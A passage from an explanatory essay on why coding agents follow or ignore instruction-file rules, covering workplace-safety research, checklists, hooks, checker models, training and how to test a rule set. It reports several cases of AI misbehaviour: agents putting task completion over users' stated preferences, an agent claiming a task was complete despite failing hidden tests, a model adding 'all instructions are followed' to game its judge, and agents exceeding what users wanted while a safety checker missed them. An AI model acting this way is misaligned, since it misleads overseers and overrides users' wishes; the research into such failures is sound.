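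Extra rules take a doctor's time away from other patients, but an agent has no fixed working day. When an instruction file asks for more tests, the agent can usually run them by making the session longer. Extra rules therefore mostly raise the cost of running the agent, as in the experiments by Gloaguen and colleagues. A longer session may still trigger compaction, and a single answer can reach its length limit.

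Models don't consistently follow newer rules better than older ones, either. They did in long conversations, but GPT-4o mini did worse on rules near the end of Kutomanov's long lists.

### Breaking rules on purpose

Someone with enough time who remembers a rule may still decide not to follow it. According to Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues (2016), in *Bending The Rules*, people mainly break workplace rules for these reasons:

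- They expect that they will have to bend the rules to get the work done.
- They feel experienced enough to do the job without following the procedure.
- They see an opportunity for a short cut or a better method.
- Poor planning leaves them to improvise.

The number of rules isn't on the list, although it could contribute to the first reason, because a worker with 40 rules is more likely than one with five to find that some get in the way. For *Identifying violation-provoking conditions in a healthcare setting*, researchers observed and interviewed 23 senior anaesthetists. They concluded that violations depended on the rule, the situation, and the anaesthetist, both as an individual and as a member of a profession. Studies like these explain why people break rules, but they can't measure how adherence changes as a rulebook grows.

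Whether such violations are a problem depends on one's view of rules. *Working to rule, or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013), a review of research on workplace safety rules since 1986, contrasts two views. In the first, experts work out the best method in advance, managers impose it, and any deviation is an error or an offence. In the second, no rule anticipates every situation, and part of a worker's skill is knowing how to adapt it. A nurse who departs from a procedure may be careless on the first view and competent on the second, and a low adherence score doesn't show which.

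Safety researchers use the term "safety clutter" for procedures, paperwork and activities that people carry out in the name of safety without making the work safer. Clutter can come from rules that are duplicated, applied too widely or more detailed than necessary. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), a report on research in construction, describes obsolete practices that continue out of habit. After serious incidents, companies often imposed requirements even on work without the relevant risk. A safety coordinator said of one generic policy that "it does not match what we actually do now".

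Clutter could reduce adherence to useful rules in two ways. It takes up workers' time, as extra guidelines take up doctors' time. It can also make workers cynical, so that they treat the rulebook as a formality and complete the paperwork without doing what it is meant to ensure. This second effect resembles the distrust that false alarms produce, but complaints about clutter are only indirect evidence of it. The coordinator's remark shows that a policy was out of date, but not whether anyone followed the other policies less because of it. A better test would be to remove the obsolete rules at some construction sites, then compare how often workers there and at other sites followed the rules that both groups still had.

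### Checklists that helped, and one that didn't

Adding a procedure can also make people follow older ones more often. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud at three points in an operation. A 2009 study led by Alex Haynes compared patients in eight hospitals around the world before and after the hospitals introduced the checklist. The researchers tracked six safety measures, and teams carried out all six in 57% of operations after the change, up from 34%. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%.

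These hospitals had no comparison group, so other changes could have contributed. A 2014 study led by David Urbach found much smaller improvements after 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, adopted surgical checklists. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, and neither change was statistically significant. Some teams may have ticked the boxes without really doing the checks. The hospitals' already low death rates may also have left less room for improvement.

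Even the successful result doesn't show that longer rulebooks are harmless. Many of the checklist's items were things a good team was already supposed to do, and the checklist had the team go through them when they mattered. It also came with training and attention from hospital leaders. Putting the same 19 items into a manual would lengthen the manual without giving staff a new occasion to read it.

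### Deciding which rules to skip

People who can't or won't follow every rule have to choose. A simple model extends the calculation for alarms in the previous section. Let p be the chance that following the rule prevents a problem, L the harm that problem would do, q the chance that someone checks, F the penalty for breaking the rule, and c the cost of following it. A purely self-interested worker who bears the harm follows the rule if:

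p · L + q · F > c

Suppose a safety form takes five minutes to complete. In one case out of 200, it prevents a problem that would take up ten hours, so it saves three minutes on average, less than the time it takes to complete. But if a supervisor checks one form in ten, and a worker loses an hour for a missing form, completing the form also avoids an average penalty of six minutes. It then saves nine minutes in total, more than the five it takes.

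More rules can change this decision even if the form stays the same. On a busy day, spending five minutes on the form may delay other work so much that it counts as ten, and the worker skips it. If the supervisor has twice as many rules to check and no more time, q may fall from one in ten to one in 20. The benefit then drops to six minutes, barely more than the five the form takes on a quiet day. Real workers don't calculate like this, and many follow rules out of habit or because they care about their colleagues. But the model shows how adding rules can lower adherence to a rule that people remember well.

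An agent's choices depend on different things:

| What influences the choice | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of following the rule | Their own time and effort | More steps, which the user pays for |
| Relevance | They may skip a rule that seems pointless | They often carry it out anyway |
| Enforcement | They may expect checks and penalties | They face checks only if the program includes them |
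| Experience | They learn over months which rules matter | They have their training, the context and any saved memories |

The difference in relevance is clearest with outdated rules. In Xu and Wu's experiment, Claude Code usually followed an obsolete instruction file even when it noticed that the code conflicted with it. An experienced programmer who noticed that the whole project used logging would probably ask before adding `print` statements.

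Agents sometimes set their own priorities, putting finishing the task ahead of a user's preference. When researchers quoted open-source projects' AI policies to them, the agents often disclosed the use of AI but never handed the work over to a person. In both cases, the agents act like a worker who follows a rule until it gets in the way of the job. Their reasons may differ, because the worker expects to gain from the shortcut, while developers train agents to complete tasks.

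Experience is perhaps the largest difference between employees and agents. A new employee may follow the whole manual because they can't tell which parts matter. After a year, they know that one rule prevents fires and that another refers to a machine the company sold. An agent knows a lot about programming from its training, but it is new to the project in each session. It can't recall the accident that led to a rule or a colleague saying that nobody uses the old form. Unless the instruction file or a saved memory supplies that background, a vital rule and an obsolete one can look equally important to the agent.

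Experience doesn't always make a person more reliable. Someone who has skipped a safety check a hundred times without an accident may conclude that it is unnecessary. But if the check prevents a disaster once in 1,000 times, there is about a 90% chance that nothing will go wrong in 100 attempts without it. An agent without a record of those attempts can't draw the same mistaken conclusion, so it is less likely than an experienced worker to drop a rule that guards against a rare disaster. It is also more likely to keep following a rule that no longer serves any purpose.

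## What restores adherence, and how to test a rule set

The right fix for a rule violation depends on why the agent broke the rule, and shortening the instruction file addresses only some of the reasons.

| Why the agent doesn't follow the rule | What can help |
|---|---|
| The program never loads it, or a summary omits it | Moving it to the main instruction file, or adding it again after compaction |
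| The agent doesn't open the skill that contains it | A more specific description, or loading the skill from the start |
| It conflicts with another rule or with the current code | Deleting or correcting one of them, or stating which has priority |
| Too many rules apply to the same output | Cutting or rewriting rules, or having the model revise its draft |
| The agent loses track of it during long work | A reminder near the end, or an automatic check |

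### Removing rules

In the best-known cut, announced in July 2026, Anthropic shortened Claude Code's system prompt by more than 80% for its newest models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports "no measurable loss" in the company's own coding tests.

Some of the deleted rules had been right only most of the time. The old prompt told the agent to "default to writing no comments", which is bad advice for very complex code or for a user who wants documentation. The new one tells it to match the comments, naming and style of the surrounding code. Anthropic also removed instructions that repeated a tool's own description, and examples of how to use tools, because newer models stuck too closely to the examples. Anthropic had found that the system prompt, skills and user requests contradicted each other about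 comments in its staff's sessions. Claude usually worked out what the user wanted, but had to think harder. Anthropic turned some of the prompt's text, such as the instructions on code review and verification, into skills instead of deleting it.

Willison (2026) interviewed Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar about the change for *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. Older models still get the full prompt, because the shorter one relies on the model's judgement. When Willison asked whether the team could be sure a new wording improves the product, Wu answered, "We don't have complete confidence". The team's tests mainly measure whether Claude completes coding tasks. The team is still adding tests for other behaviour, such as stopping partway to ask whether to continue.

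The cut therefore shows that these models could code just as well without most of the old text, but not that Claude now follows the remaining rules more often. Anthropic published no adherence rates from before or after the cut, and coding scores are a poor measure of adherence. The cut also changed the number of rules, their wording, the prompt's length and its contradictions all at once. Willison also quotes OpenAI's advice for GPT-5.6, which reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal coding runs and used 41–66% fewer tokens. Those scores don't measure adherence to individual rules either.

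### Rules worth keeping

An agent can infer a naming style from the surrounding code, but not a rule to ask before installing a package. *ZORO* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored these two kinds of rule separately. With the rules in AGENTS.md and no other help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 59% of the rules about how code should be written, but only 35% of the rules about what to do while writing it, such as running a migration after changing a database's structure. Deleting a rule of the second kind may leave the agent with no other way to learn it.

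Anthropic makes a similar exception. It recommends leaving out what Claude can see in the project and using most of CLAUDE.md for "gotchas", such as that all type definitions belong in one particular file.

Rules about visible style can be necessary too. "Match the surrounding code" is the wrong instruction for a project halfway through replacing `print` with logging. In tests by Mohammadi and colleagues, agents copied the better approach in existing code only a third of the time when no written standard required it.

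Osmani's *Audit your Agent files* (2026) describes developers who are afraid to delete instructions because quality might drop and they have no easy way to compare configurations. Every few weeks, Osmani runs `/doctor`, a Claude Code command that helps trim skills and instruction files, and asks whether each instruction is still worth keeping. That is easier to judge if someone recorded why each instruction was added.

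Even a short rules file can do harm. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), adding a 278-word file lowered one coding agent's score on hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%. In one case, the agent reported a task complete although it had failed most of the hidden tests.

### Moving rules into code

Some rules don't have to depend on the model at all. A hook can enforce "Run the tests before committing" in Claude Code as follows:

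1. The model asks to run `git commit`.
2. Before running it, the program looks in its settings for hooks that apply to this kind of command.
3. It starts the hook's script and passes it the proposed command.
4. The script runs the tests. If they pass, it ends with exit code 0. If they fail, it prints the reason and ends with exit code 2.
5. After a 0, the program goes on to its usual permission check. After a 2, it cancels the commit and gives the reason to the model, which can fix the code and try again.

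A hook can fail to enforce a rule. Anthropic warns that if the script ends with any other error code, the action goes ahead, so a script that crashes may not block the action. A hook that runs only for the file-editing tools misses changes the agent makes with shell commands. A hook that runs after an action can't undo it. If a hook keeps the agent from finishing, Claude Code overrides it after eight blocks in a row without progress.

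Hooks often run tools that programmers already use. A linter reports code that breaks set rules, such as a limit of 79 characters per line, while a formatter rewrites the code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed that limit only 2% of the time when it was given alongside five other rules, but a formatter could have fixed most of the long lines afterwards. Automated tests check what the code does, and they can also enforce some rules about its structure, for example by failing if the user interface connects directly to the database. Many projects run linters and tests again on a server whenever someone proposes a change, which catches violations by both people and agents, even if the agent had no hooks.

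*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) measured how well checks written in code work. The agents served customers of a simulated airline under a written policy, but their tools carried out any well-formed request, even one the policy prohibited. In 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures, the database ended up wrong without any error message. Four checks on proposed actions raised the model's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of runs gave nearly the same gain. In a smaller test, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%.

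Reddy and colleagues then audited five checks, the four from the main test and one on basic economy fares. They counted a block as wrong if the correct solution to the task included the blocked action.

| What the check was meant to block | Blocks | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling a booking that can't be cancelled | 161 | 161 |
| Changing a record the agent hadn't read | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage changes that break the policy | 42 | 2 |
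| Violations of the basic economy rules | 18 | 15 |
| Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

The baggage check was wrong 95% of the time. Of the five checks, only the cancellation check clearly helped. Removing any one of the other four raised the success rate by three to six percentage points, although differences that small could be due to chance. A project can therefore accumulate useless checks as well as useless rules. Even when a check correctly blocks an action, the agent may keep retrying it and fail the task. In one task, the agent did this and failed all five attempts.

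*SOCpilot* (2026) reports that a check written in code, applied to models' plans for handling security incidents, cut policy violations to nearly zero without reducing how much of the task the plans covered. But every violation involved one of two rules about getting approval, so the experiment hardly tested the other rules.

General-purpose checks make more mistakes than checks written for one rule. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test in which such checks caught about 70% of attacks on agents but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. If one run in 100 contained an attack, only about 2% of the alarms would be real.

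### Checking with a model

A second model can try to judge whether a review nitpicks about style, which code can't do. A Claude Code hook can send a yes-or-no question to a model, by default the small Claude Haiku, or start a separate agent that inspects the files before answering.

The best figures on such checkers concern dangerous actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker that decides whether an agent may act without asking the user. The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because those might persuade it to approve something harmful. A quick first stage flags doubtful actions, and a second stage reasons about them before deciding.

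| | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage nearly eliminates false alarms but misses more real problems. The first column is based on 10,000 actions in Anthropic employees' sessions, but the second is based on only 52 cases where an agent went beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but treated a vague request, such as "clean up the PR", as permission.

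People may be worse than the checker at catching dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work and one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, much as people respond less to repeated alarms. They may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects.

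A checker's error rates on ordinary project rules could be quite different. In tests by Harada and colleagues, for example, GPT-4o passed many answers that broke rules.

Another option is to make the agent show that it followed the rules. The system that Ma and colleagues built attaches the relevant rules to each step of the agent's plan and does not mark a step complete until the agent submits evidence, such as code or a test, that it followed them. Two human graders found that agents followed 51% of the rules without the system, 68% with the rules attached to the plan, and 80% when evidence was also required. A single violation in a session counted as a failure. For rules about the work process, adherence rose from 35% to 87%. The full system used about four times as many tokens, and each figure comes from nine sessions. Many of the remaining failures involved ambiguous rules that agents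 had followed literally, so better wording might have prevented some of them.

### Training on long lists

Developers can also train models to follow many rules at once. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

It is difficult to produce long lists of rules that don't contradict each other. In *RECAST*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) extracted properties from existing answers, such as the number of paragraphs. The properties of each answer had to be compatible because one text satisfied them all. They added these properties to the original requests as rules, producing 30,000 training examples. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on the examples and rewarded it for the share of rules it followed. On the hardest level of their test, it followed every rule in 6.5% of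 its answers, compared with 3.5% for Meta's own instruction-trained version (apparently 13 and seven answers out of 200). Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best large model they tested, managed 13.5%.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained Llama 4 Maverick with a reward given only when an answer met every item on a checklist. This raised the share of answers that met the whole checklist from 51.4% to 58.1%, while giving partial credit raised it only to 53.6%. Partial credit worked better than the all-or-nothing reward for instructions carried through a conversation (64.4% against 56.4%), but it made the model worse than before training on complex single requests.

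In the project's first experiments, the model learned to add remarks like "all instructions are followed", and the judge that scored its answers wrongly gave them high scores. He et al. solved this by training a better judge and adding a checklist item against such remarks.

Later work has used longer lists. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 1,000 requests with 10 to 40 criteria each, giving partial credit. The share of criteria it met on new requests rose by 15.5 percentage points, and its score on the AdvancedIF test rose by 8.4. The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells this kind of training data. On their own test, the best model in June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every criterion in 40.4% of tasks. Each task has about 21 criteria, so if failures were independent, a model would get roughly that score by meeting each criterion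 96% of the time. *Rufus-Air* (2026) returns to all-or-nothing rewards, using 14,000 requests with rules that code can check. In some of its training data, users challenge the system prompt, and the model must keep following it.

None of these projects measured adherence to the same rule in both short and long lists. Their training improves performance on long lists, but it might do so by making models follow every rule more reliably, without reducing how much each added rule lowers adherence to the others.

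### Testing a rule set

A team that suspects its other rules of weakening "Run the tests before committing" can find out with an experiment:

1. Write a program that reads the session record and determines whether the agent ran the tests between its last edit and its commit.
2. Choose typical tasks that end in a commit.
3. Prepare one instruction file with only this rule and one with all the rules. A third file without the rule shows how often the agent runs the tests anyway.
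4. Run every task several times with each file, always from a fresh copy of the project and with the same model and settings. Mix the order of the runs, so that a change in the service affects all the files equally.
5. Compare how often the agent ran the tests with each file.

If adherence is lower with the full file, testing a version padded with neutral text to the same length can show whether the rules or the amount of text is the cause. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* included a neutral file, but because of a script error, the runs with that file were the only ones without a technical barrier in three of the four security tests. Any differences in those tests could therefore come from the missing barrier instead of the file.

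The tasks and rules have to be the same in every version. Voria and colleagues found that Copilot's changes complied with instructions 66.0% of the time, compared with 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. But the agents had different instruction files, so Copilot may have had easier rules.

Single runs are also a poor guide. GPT-4o mini succeeded in 29.6% of its runs in the airline test, but only 8.0% of the tasks went right all five times. The number of trials needed depends on the size of the drop the team wants to detect. For a drop from p₁ to p₂, the approximate number for each file is:

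n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a drop from 95% to 90%:

n = 7.84 · (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430

| Adherence with the short file | Adherence with the full file | Trials per file |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | About 70 |
| 95% | 85% | About 140 |
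| 95% | 90% | About 430 |
| 65% | 60% | About 1,470 |

A few anecdotes can't reliably show a difference this small. If true adherence fell from 95% to 90% and the team ran ten trials with each file, the full file would produce more failures than the other only 48% of the time.

The formula assumes that trials are independent, but functions from the same session usually aren't. If each session has m trials and the correlation between them is ρ, the team needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many trials. With 15 functions per session and a correlation of 0.3, that is 5.2 times as many, or about 150 sessions per file instead of 29. Kutomanov cites work by Miller showing that ignoring such correlation can make the margin of error look a third of its true size.

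Repeated runs of one task are related too, so Reddy and colleagues resampled whole tasks. They repeatedly drew a random set of tasks from the originals, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference between the two conditions each time. The spread of those differences gives the margin of error.

A team that tests 39 rules separately should also expect about two false alarms at the 5% level even if adherence has not changed. It can choose the most important rules in advance, or repeat the test with new runs for any rule where adherence seems to have declined.

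Detecting the five-point drop takes about 860 sessions with one commit each, which may be more effort than the answer is worth. Even at the better rate, 95%, one commit in 20 goes ahead without tests. If that is unacceptable, the team needs a hook whatever the result.
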